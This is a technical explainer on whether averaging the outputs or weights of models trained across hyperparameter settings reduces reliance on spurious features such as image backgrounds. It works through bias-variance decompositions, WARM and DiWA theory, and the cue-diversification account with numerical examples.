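# Does averaging models trained across hyperparameter settings remove spurious correlations?

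## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network trained on labelled examples can learn to rely on any property that correlates with the label in those examples, even if the correlation doesn't hold elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call a correlation that fails in this way spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. The animal's shape also predicts the label in the training photographs, and would still predict it on a beach.

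Suppose an engineer trains this classifier twenty times on the same photographs. Each time she picks a different learning rate, which sets how far the network's parameters move at each step, and a different weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. These are *hyperparameters*, settings she chooses before training starts. Other hyperparameters include the number of training steps and dropout, the share of the network that is randomly switched off at each step. All twenty models score about the same on ordinary test photographs, nearly all of which have the usual backgrounds. But twelve use only the animal's shape, while eight also use the background and weigh it heavily enough to override the shape. She can't easily tell which eight. Could she average all twenty and get a model that ignores the background?

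The hope is that averaging keeps what the runs agree on, here the shape, and drops the rest. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) argue this for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. They argue that averaging the parameters of runs with different hyperparameters preserves the predictive mechanisms that every run learns and gives less weight to features that only some runs learn. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) propose much the same for language models in general, that merging preserves the knowledge models share and tends to erase the knowledge they do not. Their formal version is looser. It places the merged model's score on any test of knowledge somewhere between the lowest and highest scores of the original models, so it barely limits how much the merged model might use a cue that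 eight models use and twelve do not.

### Features, runs and test data

A *run* is one complete training of one model, with its own hyperparameters, random seed and data order. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial values of any new layers. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) counts the seed as part of the hyperparameter configuration, but keeping it separate is useful because two runs can differ due to the seed alone. An experimenter who changes the seed and the learning rate together cannot tell whether the learning rate caused the difference.

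The background is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Shape is a *core feature* because it predicts the label in every setting of interest. The distinction depends on how the model will be used as well as on its training data. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. On a farm where the cows never leave the grass and the camels never leave the sand, the background would be enough to tell them apart.

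The number of runs that use a feature doesn't determine whether it is core. A *run-specific feature* is one that only some runs learn to use, like the background in eight of the twenty runs. A *shared feature* is one that all or nearly all runs learn to use, like the shape. If all twenty models had relied on the background, it would have been a shared feature and still a shortcut.

*In-distribution* test data resemble the training data, with the same mix of pastures and deserts. *Out-of-distribution* data can differ from the training data in two ways. In a *correlation shift*, the relation between inputs and labels changes. For example, if cows appear on sand as often as on grass, the background no longer predicts the animal. In a *diversity shift*, the inputs are different but their relation to the labels stays the same, as with pencil drawings of cows in pastures and camels in deserts.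 A model that relies on the background may still classify the drawings correctly, so accuracy on them is poor evidence of whether a model uses the shortcut.

Real test sets often mix the two kinds of shift. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds during training. One test set paired the same backgrounds with different digits, which is close to a pure correlation shift. Another used backgrounds absent from training. This also breaks the shortcut, but it changes what the pictures look like, so a gain in accuracy there could come from relying less on the shortcut or from handling unfamiliar backgrounds better.

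*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 photographs: 490 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 490 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. A model that used only the background would get 980 right, so its overall accuracy would be 98 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

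### Two ways to average

*Output averaging*, or ensembling, means running every model on the input and averaging the predictions. Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters of run $i$ and $f(x;\theta_i)$ for its output on photograph $x$. With $k$ runs, the averaged prediction is

$$f_{\text{out}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x;\theta_i).$$

The outputs can be raw scores or probabilities. Either way the engineer has to keep all twenty models and run each one on every photograph.

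*Weight averaging* means averaging the parameters first and then running the single network that results:

$$f_{\text{weight}}(x)=f\!\left(x;\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\right).$$

An averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Zaman and colleagues call the averaging model fusion, and allow some models to count more than others in the average. Wortsman and colleagues call the result a model soup when the models were fine-tuned from one pretrained model under many hyperparameter settings.

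If a model's output is linear in its parameters, the two formulas give the same answer. A neural network multiplies the parameters of one layer by those of the next, so the formulas can give very different answers. For example, a toy network with two parameters that outputs $u \cdot v \cdot x$ will output $x$ both when $u=v=1$ and when $u=v=-1$. Averaging the two outputs gives $x$, but averaging the parameters gives $u=v=0$, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input. Large networks have a vast number of equivalent parameter settings, because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore learn the same skill but encode it in different neurons, and a network with their averaged parameters may lack that skill.

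For this reason weight averaging normally needs a shared pretrained starting point. Pretraining means first training a network on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training on the task at hand, and usually does not move the parameters far. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared pairs of image classifiers that started from the same pretrained network with pairs that started from random parameters. On a set of clip-art images, the distance between the parameters of two fine-tuned models was about 178, against 822 for two models trained from scratch. Performance did not drop along the straight line between the two fine-tuned models. It dropped clearly between models trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random parameters. Wortsman and colleagues recount an experiment by Frankle and colleagues in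 which interpolating between networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave accuracy no better than chance.

*Linear mode connectivity* is the name for the good case, in which models on the straight line between two sets of parameters perform about as well as the two ends. Ramé and colleagues write it as a condition on accuracy, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

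$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1)+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(\theta_2).$$

A shared start makes this likely but does not guarantee it. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned models mainly at high learning rates. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in the random seed. The copies fell into two clusters. Models in one cluster treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words, while those in the other were sensitive to syntax.

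A shape model and a background model differ in the way the engineer needs, but she may not be able to usefully average their parameters. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained image classifiers with and without a small planted box whose position gave away the label. They found no good straight path between the two kinds of model, even after reordering the neurons to match. Ramé and colleagues accordingly describe a "delicate trade-off" between keeping runs connected and letting them differ, which doesn't arise when averaging outputs.

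### What "remove" can mean

To illustrate with invented numbers, let $h$ be the evidence from the animal's shape, $+1$ for a clear cow and $-1$ for a clear camel, and let $g$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A positive score means the model predicts "cow". The twelve shape models output $h$, and the other eight output $h+2g$.

On a cow on a beach, the twelve runs give $1$ and the eight give $-1$, which is wrong. Averaging the twenty outputs gives $0.2$, which is right. The averaged score is $h+0.8g$, and it correctly labels every clear picture of either animal on either background. On clear pictures of cows on beaches, a single run picked at random is right 60 per cent of the time, and the average is always right. But the averaged score still depends on the background, since the same cow scores $1.8$ on grass and $0.2$ on sand. If a fence hides half of the cow, so that $h=0.5$, the averaged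 score on the beach is $-0.3$ and the answer is "camel", whereas a model that used only shape would still answer "cow".

So a claim that averaging removes a spurious feature could mean that the feature has *no effect* on the prediction any more, which would require $h+0g$. Or it could mean that the feature has a *smaller effect*. In the example the background's coefficient falls from $2$ in the eight models to $0.8$ in the average, though it was zero in the other twelve, so "smaller" needs a stated baseline. (Weight averaging can shrink the contribution of a minority feature further than this, under assumptions that Ramé and colleagues set out.)

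It could also mean only that the models' *errors cancel*. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the training photographs show black dogs on floors, cows with dotted fur on grass, and camels with brown fur on sand. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background, and its scores for dog, cow and camel are $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$. Another uses shape and fur, and its scores are $(0.4, 0, 0.6)$. Both models are wrong, but their average is $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, which gives the correct answer, "dog".

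Both models still use their shortcuts. If the dog were on a floor instead, and the background's $0.6$ went to "dog" rather than "cow", the average would become $(0.7, 0, 0.3)$. Lin and colleagues count this kind of error cancellation as a success, and in terms of accuracy it is. They argue that an average performs better on shifted data because it uses more spurious features, each with less influence. Averaging can therefore cancel errors and also reduce each feature's effect, but a drop in errors does not measure that effect.

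The measurement that bears on reliance is to change the shortcut, hold everything else fixed and watch the prediction. Let $x'$ be the photograph $x$ with the same cow cut out and pasted onto sand. For run $i$, compute

$$\Delta_i=f(x;\theta_i)-f(x';\theta_i).$$

In the example, $\Delta_i$ is $0$ for a shape model, $4$ for a background model and $1.6$ for the average of all twenty outputs. If the averaged model's change is zero on every photograph, the feature has no effect on it. If the change is smaller than for a stated baseline, the effect is smaller. If accuracy has improved but the separate runs respond to the background as strongly as before, their errors are cancelling. Lubana and colleagues define reliance similarly, but use the loss (the training measure of error) instead of the raw score. They call a model invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute does not raise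 its loss. They tested models on images with the planted cue present, absent or randomised, and on images that kept the cue but randomised the natural picture.

Overall accuracy on shifted data measures reliance on the background less directly. Beach photographs may also differ from pasture photographs in light or sharpness, and averaging can reduce errors unrelated to the background. Even a direct measure can leave the cause of a change unclear. Hidayat counted how often a model's answer matched the digit that the image's background had accompanied in training, and noted that this rate could fall for the averaged prediction either because each member relies less on the background or because the members' disagreements cancel out. Distinguishing these explanations requires running the same test on each member separately.

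### The two premises

The hope depends on spurious features being run-specific and core features being shared. In the cow example, this means that only some settings of the learning rate and weight decay lead a model to use the background, while all or nearly all runs learn the shape. Both conditions hold in the example only by assumption. If all twenty classifiers had used the background, averaging would have kept it. If only a few had learned the shape, averaging would have weakened that too.

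Ramé and colleagues support the idea with an analogy to work on invariance, in which researchers look for features that predict the label equally well across several environments. In the version Arjovsky and colleagues describe, 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs might stand on pasture and 90 per cent in another's, and that variation is evidence that the background is spurious. In the analogy, training runs correspond to countries. But the engineer's twenty runs all learn from the same photographs, so the background predicts the animal equally well in every run's data, and any variation between runs has to come from the training itself.

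## Theory: averaging removes errors that differ between runs, not errors they share

A common reason to expect averaging to help, given in the dataset paper *Shifts* (2021), is that the members of an ensemble rely on different spurious correlations, so the effects partly cancel. A short calculation with squared error shows how much can cancel and what is left.

### The squared error of an average

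Let $y$ be the right score for a photograph, $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The engineer draws $M$ hyperparameter settings at random from one range and trains a run with each. Write $f_i$ for the score from run $i$, and $\bar f$ for the mean score over all the runs she might have trained. Her average misses the right score by

$$y-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i=(y-\bar f)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f).$$

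Now square both sides and take the expectation over her draws. The cross term vanishes because each deviation $f_i-\bar f$ is zero on average. The squared sum contains $M$ products of a run's deviation with itself and $M(M-1)$ products of two different runs' deviations. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_i\Big)^2\Big]=\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

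The *bias*, $y-\bar f$, is the error of the population's mean prediction, and it does not depend on $M$. The *variance* is the expected squared distance of a single run from that mean, and averaging $M$ runs divides it by $M$. The *covariance* measures how much two runs in the same average deviate from that mean in the same direction. As $M$ grows, the error approaches the squared bias plus the covariance.

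Suppose every run has a shared error of 0.6 plus an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 0.36. The expected squared error of one model is $0.6^2+0.36=0.72$. Averaging ten models reduces it to $0.36+0.036=0.396$, but more models cannot bring it below 0.36. If the random errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.18. Averaging ten models then gives $0.36+0.036+0.9\times0.18=0.558$, and more models cannot bring it below 0.54. At a correlation of 1, every run makes the same error, so averaging leaves the expected squared error at 0.72.

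Even if the engineer draws each setting independently, the runs' errors can be correlated because of what the runs share, above all the training photographs. If she treats the photographs as a random sample, a quirk of this particular set pushes all her runs the same way and counts as covariance. If she treats them as fixed, the covariance is zero and the same quirk counts as bias. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimates from a fixed training set overstate the bias and understate the variance by the same amount. The error that averaging can't remove is the same either way, since she has only one set of photographs.

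The formula is exact for squared error, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) states that no other loss is known to have an exact split of this kind. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right label a low probability. Gupta and colleagues show that averaging log-probabilities leaves the cross-entropy version of the bias unchanged, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it. Averaging probabilities lowered the bias in their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Whatever the loss, averaging does not remove a shortcut that all runs use in the same way.

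### Averaging weights adds a distance term

So far the engineer has averaged outputs. Two years before *WARM*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), extended the calculation to averaged weights. Their method, DiWA, fine-tunes one pretrained network many times with different hyperparameters and averages the resulting weights. The expected squared error becomes

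$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}+O(\bar\Delta^2),$$

where $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected square of the largest distance between any run's weights and the average weights. They call this the *locality* term. Close to the average weights, a run's output is roughly the averaged network's output plus a correction proportional to the run's displacement. The displacements sum to zero, so those corrections cancel, and the remainder grows with the square of the distance.

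In the toy network $u\cdot v\cdot x$, averaging the outputs of two runs gives a slightly different result from averaging their weights. For runs at $u=v=1.1$ and $u=v=0.9$, the averaged output is $1.01x$, while the network with averaged weights outputs $x$.

The locality term is only an order of magnitude, and it provides no guarantee for weights that lie far apart, like the toy network's earlier runs at $1$ and $-1$. In practice, Ramé and colleagues relax the locality requirement and require only linear mode connectivity. Lee and Ngo (2025) write in *On Defining Neural Averaging* that it is still unclear why averaging weights works as well as it does, and they expect worse results when the models come from distant regions of the loss landscape. The trade-off between keeping runs connected and letting them differ appears in the formula as a trade-off between the locality term and the covariance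 term.

### How the two kinds of shift enter the formula

Ramé and colleagues take the distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift from *OoD-Bench* (2021), a study that estimates how much of each a dataset contains. They argue that correlation shift raises the bias and diversity shift raises the variance. If so, averaging can help only with diversity shift.

Their argument about bias compares the right answer in the training domain, $f_S(x)$, with the right answer at test time, $f_T(x)$. They assume a *small in-distribution bias*: on every input that the training domain can produce, the mean prediction over runs is within a small $\epsilon$ of $f_S$. This requires a large enough network, a representative dataset, and settings that train the network properly. Up to an error of order $\epsilon$, the squared bias on test data is then

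$$\int_{\text{seen}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\text{unseen}}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx.$$

Here $p_T$ is the distribution of test inputs. The integral over "seen" inputs, which can also occur in training, measures correlation shift. The integral over "unseen" inputs, where the training data do not constrain the answer, measures "support mismatch".

For example, suppose 98 per cent of the animals on grass in training are cows, and a tree hides the animal in a photograph of grass. The best score a model can learn from training for this photograph is $0.98-0.02=0.96$. If the background carries no information at test time, the best score is 0, but every well-fitted run still outputs about 0.96, and so does the average of a thousand runs.

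For the variance, they fix the training data and the initial weights and assume that the network is in the *kernel regime*. This is an idealisation of very wide networks, in which training behaves like a standard statistical method called Gaussian process regression. The initial weights determine a fixed measure of similarity $K$ between any two inputs. With $X$ for the training inputs, the variance at a new input $x$ is

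$$\text{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

The subtracted part is large when $x$ resembles the training inputs, so runs agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ramé and colleagues also assume that the training inputs all have the same norm under $K$ and barely resemble one another. The mean variance on a test set then grows with a squared distance between the training and test inputs, and does not depend on the labels.

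Experiments on changed inputs fit this part of the account. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), which calls diversity shift "covariate shift", cites results on two-dimensional datasets in which random forests (averages of many decision trees) lost less accuracy than single models. Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging fails under correlation shift because it does not reduce the bias. They report such a failure on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is the shortcut.

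### When runs disagree about the shortcut

The photograph with the hidden animal supports that conclusion, but a clear picture of a cow on a beach fits it less well. Because the cow is visible, "cow" is the right answer both in training and at test. Then $f_S=f_T$, and this photograph contributes nothing to the correlation-shift integral. Many studies of shortcuts have this structure. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) takes as its canonical case one where core features predict the training labels perfectly and spurious features predict them imperfectly.

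If many runs call this cow a camel, they have failed to fit a rare kind of training picture. The assumption of small in-distribution bias then does not hold, because it applies to every possible training input, however rare. Runs can average 98 per cent on ordinary test photographs and still violate it. (If the training data contained no cows on sand at all, the error would count as support mismatch.)

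Suppose that in a large pool of runs like the engineer's, 60 per cent use only shape and 40 per cent also use the background heavily, and that all scores are limited to the range from $-1$ to $1$. On a cow in a pasture, every run gives the correct score of 1, so there is no bias or variance. On a cow on a beach, 60 per cent of runs score 1 and 40 per cent score $-1$, so the mean is 0.2, the bias is 0.8 and the variance is 0.96. The expected squared error is $0.64+0.96=1.6$ for one run and 0.736 for an average of ten, and it approaches 0.64 as the number of runs grows. Most of a single run's error on the beach image is variance, which arises only because the cow is on the wrong background.

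The kernel-regime formula cannot represent this disagreement. In that regime, the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, so one run cannot learn a feature that another ignores. The formula also omits learning rate, weight decay and dropout, all of which DiWA varies to make its runs differ.

Averaging can therefore remove some error under correlation shift, so the claim that it fails there is too broad. The bias argument concerns the mean prediction over runs, and single runs can fall well above or below that mean. When they differ because only some of them use the shortcut, averaging removes the error this variation causes. It cannot remove the remaining 0.64, the square of the 0.8 bias, because that bias reflects how much the pool relies on the background on average. More runs from the same pool bring the average closer to that level of reliance but do not lower it.

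### What a wider range of hyperparameters changes

The engineer can also draw her settings from a wider range. The formula still applies, because all her runs still come from one distribution, but that distribution has its own mean prediction, variance, covariance and spread of weights. The rule that averaging leaves the bias unchanged applies only when comparing an average with single runs *from the same range*, so she can't use it to predict whether a wide range has less bias than a narrow one.

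Gupta and colleagues made that comparison on CIFAR-100. Ensembles that mixed network depths, widths or training hyperparameters had lower bias and higher variance than ensembles that varied only the seed. Mixing depths lowered the bias enough to beat ensembles of one depth with about the same number of parameters, but mixing widths gave no net gain. However, they measured bias on in-distribution test data, where a model can match the labels more closely, and so lower its bias, by using a shortcut.

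When the settings are a fixed list, each member of the ensemble has its own bias. *DICE* (2021) gives a version of the formula in which the ensemble's bias is the plain average of these, so errors in opposite directions cancel. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) separates the ensemble's bias from the average size of the members' individual biases. The two are equal for models of the same kind and can differ for a mixture. Differences between settings count as variance if the engineer draws the settings at random, but as a gap between the individual biases and the ensemble's if she fixes them in advance.

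A wider range of settings can also lower the bias under a true correlation shift. In the example of the photograph with the hidden animal, if half the settings produce runs that ignore the background and score 0, while the other half produce runs that score 0.96, the mean is 0.48, and the squared bias at test time falls from about 0.92 to 0.23. The general version of Ramé and colleagues' result, which drops the assumption of small in-distribution bias, accounts for this with a term for the interaction between that bias and the correlation shift. The term is negative when the two point in opposite directions.

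A hyperparameter that reliably weakens the shortcut could produce such an offset systematically, whereas they describe it as a matter of chance. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports such weakening for large learning rates. To get the offset, the engineer accepts a worse in-distribution score than 0.96.

A wide hyperparameter range also includes settings that train badly, and those runs may be weak on the core feature too. In weight averaging, a wide range increases the locality term, which is why DiWA uses mild ranges.

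### A typical run and the best run

Subtracting the expected error of a single run from the expected error of the average leaves

$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cov}-\text{var}\big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The covariance of two runs from the same distribution can't exceed their variance, so the average is at least as good as a single run in expectation, apart from the locality term, which drops out when outputs are averaged. This comparison is with a randomly chosen run, so the average may still be worse than the engineer's best run.

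Suppose half her settings give the background a weight of 0.6 and half give it 0, while all of them give shape a weight of 1. The average gives the background 0.3. On a clear photograph with a misleading background, the squared error is 0.36 for the settings that use the background, 0 for those that ignore it, and 0.09 for the average. The average's error is half the 0.18 she would expect from picking a setting at random, but still worse than ignoring the background. As with the cow behind the fence, the difference changes the answer only when the animal is hard to see.

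She would do better to use the good setting alone, if she could identify it. But in-distribution data may lead her to choose the wrong one, because the background helps on ordinary photographs in which the animal is hard to see. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes the general problem. In this example, picking one setting has a lower expected squared error than averaging only if her chance of picking the right one is above 75 per cent.

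An average can also beat all its members if each has useful information that the others lack. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model with one trained to be robust. Across eleven natural shifts, the combination averaged 74.5 per cent accuracy out-of-distribution, against 72.3 for the robust model and 65.2 for the standard one. They first calibrated both models on in-distribution data, so that each model's confidence matched its accuracy. Without calibration, an overconfident model can dominate the average. This could happen in a hyperparameter sweep if some settings produce more confident models than others.

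In their analysis, if the shortcut is missing from the test data, the standard model contributes nothing there and the combination keeps the robust model's accuracy. If the shortcut points to the wrong label, the combination's accuracy is between those of its two members. They found the same pattern on three artificial shifts of this kind.

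## Theory: how much weight a feature keeps when only some runs learn it

The error formulas describe each run only by its score, so they don't show how much the averaged model relies on the background when the engineer combines runs that use it with runs that ignore it. Two groups of researchers have answered this question with nearly identical simplified models, small enough to solve by hand. Ramé and colleagues use theirs in *WARM* to support their claim that weight averaging suppresses run-specific features, and Lin and colleagues use theirs to explain how averaging models with different shortcuts can improve accuracy.

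### A selector and a classifier

In Ramé and colleagues' version, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, say cow or camel. An input has $F$ parts, $x_1,\dots,x_F$, one for each feature. One part might carry the animal's shape and another the background. Each part $x_j$ equals $y\,z_j$ plus a little random noise, where the vector $z_j$ is the feature's fixed direction. Every feature, core or spurious, therefore predicts the label in training.

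A run has two layers. The *selector* is a list of zeros and ones, with $f_j=1$ if the run has learned feature $j$, and it adds up the parts it selects. The *classifier* is a vector $\omega$, and the run's score is the dot product of $\omega$ with that sum. Lin and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data and little noise, the best classifier for a given selection is, up to scale, the sum of the selected directions:

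$$\omega=\sum_{j} f_j\,z_j.$$

The last assumption is that the directions are orthogonal, so that $z_j\cdot z_k=0$ for any two different features. Multiplying out the score then leaves only the terms that match a feature with itself:

$$r(x)\approx\sum_{j} f_j\,(z_j\cdot x_j)\approx y\sum_{j} f_j\,|z_j|^2.$$

The squared length $|z_j|^2$ is the feature's strength. Because of orthogonality, the weight a run gives to one feature doesn't depend on which others it has learned. Real networks may not behave this way, because a run that misses the background may learn to rely more on the shape.

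Let $p_j$ be the probability that a run learns feature $j$. In the engineer's set of twenty classifiers, $p_j$ is 1 for the shape and 0.4 for the background.

### Outputs keep p, weights keep p squared

If the engineer averages the outputs of very many runs, feature $j$ contributes to a fraction $p_j$ of them, so the average score approaches

$$\sum_j p_j\,(z_j\cdot x_j).$$

When she averages weights, she averages the selectors and the classifiers separately. The average selector has the value $p_j$ in position $j$, and the average classifier is $\sum_j p_j z_j$. The input passes through both, so feature $j$ picks up the factor twice:

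$$\sum_j p_j^2\,(z_j\cdot x_j).$$

Multiplying out the averaged network also explains the square. The result is the average score over all pairs of one run's classifier and one run's selector. A feature contributes to a pair only if the selector passes it on and the classifier uses it. For two independent runs, the chance of both is $p_j\times p_j$. Ramé and colleagues call this an "AND-mask". A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under either method, while one that half the runs learn keeps a half under output averaging and a quarter under weight averaging.

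In the engineer's case, eight of the twenty runs use the background, with strength 2 compared with 1 for the shape. Output averaging gave $h+0.8g$. Under the assumptions of this model, weight averaging gives $h+0.32g$, because $0.4^2\times2=0.32$, so the averaged network still uses the background, but less. For the cow half hidden behind a fence on a beach, the score rises from $-0.3$ to $0.18$, and the answer changes from "camel" to "cow".

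Only the ratios between feature weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted label. If runs learn the shape with probability $p_c$ and the background with probability $p_s$, output averaging multiplies the background's influence relative to the shape's by $p_s/p_c$, and weight averaging multiplies it by $(p_s/p_c)^2$. If both probabilities are 0.5, neither kind of averaging changes the balance.

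Ramé and colleagues stop at the limit of infinitely many runs. The finite case is not theirs, but it follows from counting pairs. With $M$ runs there are $M^2$ pairs. In $M$ of them a run's classifier meets its own selector, and the feature is present with probability $p$. In the other $M(M-1)$ two different runs meet, and the probability is $p^2$. The expected weight is therefore

$$\frac{p}{M}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)p^2.$$

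For $p=0.2$ and $M=10$, this is $0.02+0.036=0.056$, compared with 0.2 for output averaging. With only two runs it is 0.12, so much of the extra suppression requires more than two runs.

Those are expectations over many possible sweeps. In any one sweep, the weight is the square of the fraction of runs that learned the feature. With ten runs and $p=0.2$, the feature disappears in about one sweep in nine because no run learns it. In about one sweep in eight, four or more runs learn it, and it keeps a weight of at least 0.16.

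### When the square applies to a real network

Ramé and colleagues add that a network with $L$ layers would give $p^L$ instead of $p^2$ if similar assumptions held at every layer. Taken literally, this means that with twelve layers, a feature that nine runs in ten learn would keep only 28 per cent of its weight.

An expansion by Lin and colleagues suggests why fine-tuned networks needn't behave like this. They write the output of a two-layer network, fine-tuned from pretrained weights, as a sum of three kinds of term, ignoring a small remainder. Some terms involve only the pretrained weights, others are linear in the changes that fine-tuning makes to one layer, and the rest multiply a change in one layer by a change in the other. Averaging outputs and averaging weights give the same result except in these product terms.

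Lin and colleagues use the expansion to show that their simplified model captures the difference between the two methods. The expansion also shows that weight averaging squares the fraction of runs that learn a feature only in some cases. Suppose part of a network computes $b\cdot a\cdot g$, where $g$ is the background, $a$ is how strongly the network detects it, and $b$ is how strongly that detection affects the answer. Suppose a fifth of the runs learn the shortcut. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0 and a run that learns the shortcut raises both to 1, output averaging gives $0.2g$ and weight averaging gives $0.2\times0.2\,g=0.04g$. But if the pretrained network already detects the background, $a$ is 1 in every run and learning the shortcut only raises $b$ from 0 to 1, so both methods give $0.2g$.

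A network pretrained on a large collection of photographs has very likely learned to detect grass before anyone fine-tunes it on cows and camels, so the engineer can't count on the square to suppress the shortcut she is most worried about. The square is more plausible for features that a run has to build from scratch during fine-tuning, such as those it needs to memorise odd examples. Ramé and colleagues use it to explain why averaged weights reproduce deliberately mislabelled training examples less often than averaged outputs do.

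### The rival account: more cues, so their errors rarely coincide

Lin and colleagues use the selector and classifier to ask how often an averaged model gives the right answer after the correlations change. Their version has three classes, say dogs, cows and camels. Core features always point to the right class. Spurious features, or *cues*, all point to the right class in training, but at test time each cue breaks independently with probability $q$, and a broken cue points to one of the three classes at random. (Lin and colleagues call this probability $p$, but it is unrelated to the chance that a run learns a feature.) At test time, a cue therefore points to each wrong class with probability $q/3$ and to the right one with probability $1-2q/3$.

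Every feature a model has learned adds one point to the class it indicates. In their worked example, one model has learned two core features and three cues. For a test dog, "dog" starts with two points. If all three cues indicate "cow", the model answers "cow" by three points to two, which happens with probability $(q/3)^3$, and the same goes for "camel". If two cues indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, that wrong class ties with "dog" at two points each, and the model is right half the time. The accuracy is

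$$1-\frac{2q^3}{27}-\frac12\cdot\frac{2q^3}{9}=1-\frac{5q^3}{27}.$$

At $q=0.9$, when nearly every correlation has broken, this is 86.5 per cent. The proposition as printed gives $1-q^3/9$, or 91.9 per cent, because it includes ties but omits outright errors. Its proof and the accompanying simulations both give about 86.5 per cent.

Another model has learned two different core features and three different cues, so its accuracy is also 86.5 per cent. In the average of the two, "dog" starts with four points against six cues. An outright error now requires all six cues to indicate the same wrong class, or five to do so while the sixth indicates the other wrong class. Including ties, the accuracy is

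$$1-\frac{2q^5}{81}-\frac{17q^6}{729},$$

which is 97.3 per cent at $q=0.9$. The brown dog on grass was a small case of the same thing.

The accuracy gain is large, but the average depends on spurious features as much as each model did. Spurious features contribute three of the five points in a single model and six of the ten in the average. Each spurious feature's share falls from a fifth to a tenth, but their combined share remains three fifths.

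The gain therefore depends on the cues failing independently. Suppose instead that all six always point to the same class, and that this class is still right with probability 0.4. Whenever the cues are wrong, they outweigh the core features by six points to four in the average and by three to two in a single model, so the average and the single model would each be right 40 per cent of the time. Cues could easily fail together, for example if photographs from a new place differ in background, light and camera all at once.

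In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, when a cue breaks, it breaks for a whole class. If grass replaces the floor behind one test dog, it does so behind all of them. The 97.3 per cent is therefore an average over many possible test sets. The model recognises almost every dog in most of them and almost none in a few. Averaging models makes the bad test sets rarer, but the model still recognises almost no dogs when one occurs.

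Lin and colleagues regard the usual theoretical standard, accuracy under the worst possible shift, as too pessimistic to explain why averaging works in practice. That is a fair reason to study the average case. But averaging does not improve the worst case, which matters to anyone who needs good worst-group accuracy. The averaged model still fails completely when six cues point the wrong way. Spreading reliance over many cues is better than concentrating it on a few, but worse than using only core features, which in the same model would classify essentially every picture correctly.

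### How the gain depends on overlap

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues derive an approximate formula. A model with $n_c$ core features and $n_s$ cues has accuracy

$$F_q\!\left(\frac{(1-q)\,n_s+n_c}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right),$$

where $F_q$ is a function that rises with its argument. The numerator is the expected lead of the right class over any one wrong class. The denominator reflects how much that lead varies with which cues break.

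Averaging the outputs of two models of this size that have $o$ cues in common doubles the numerator and changes the denominator to $\sqrt{2n_s+2o}$. The argument grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ if the models share no cues, and stays the same if they share all of them, in which case averaging doesn't help. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found almost no gain from averaging on images with a single planted cue, which every model had learned.

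The formula also covers averaging with a much weaker model. At $q=0.9$, a model with five core features and twenty cues has an argument of 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has twenty other cues and no core features lowers the argument to 1.42, so the average is less accurate than the better model.

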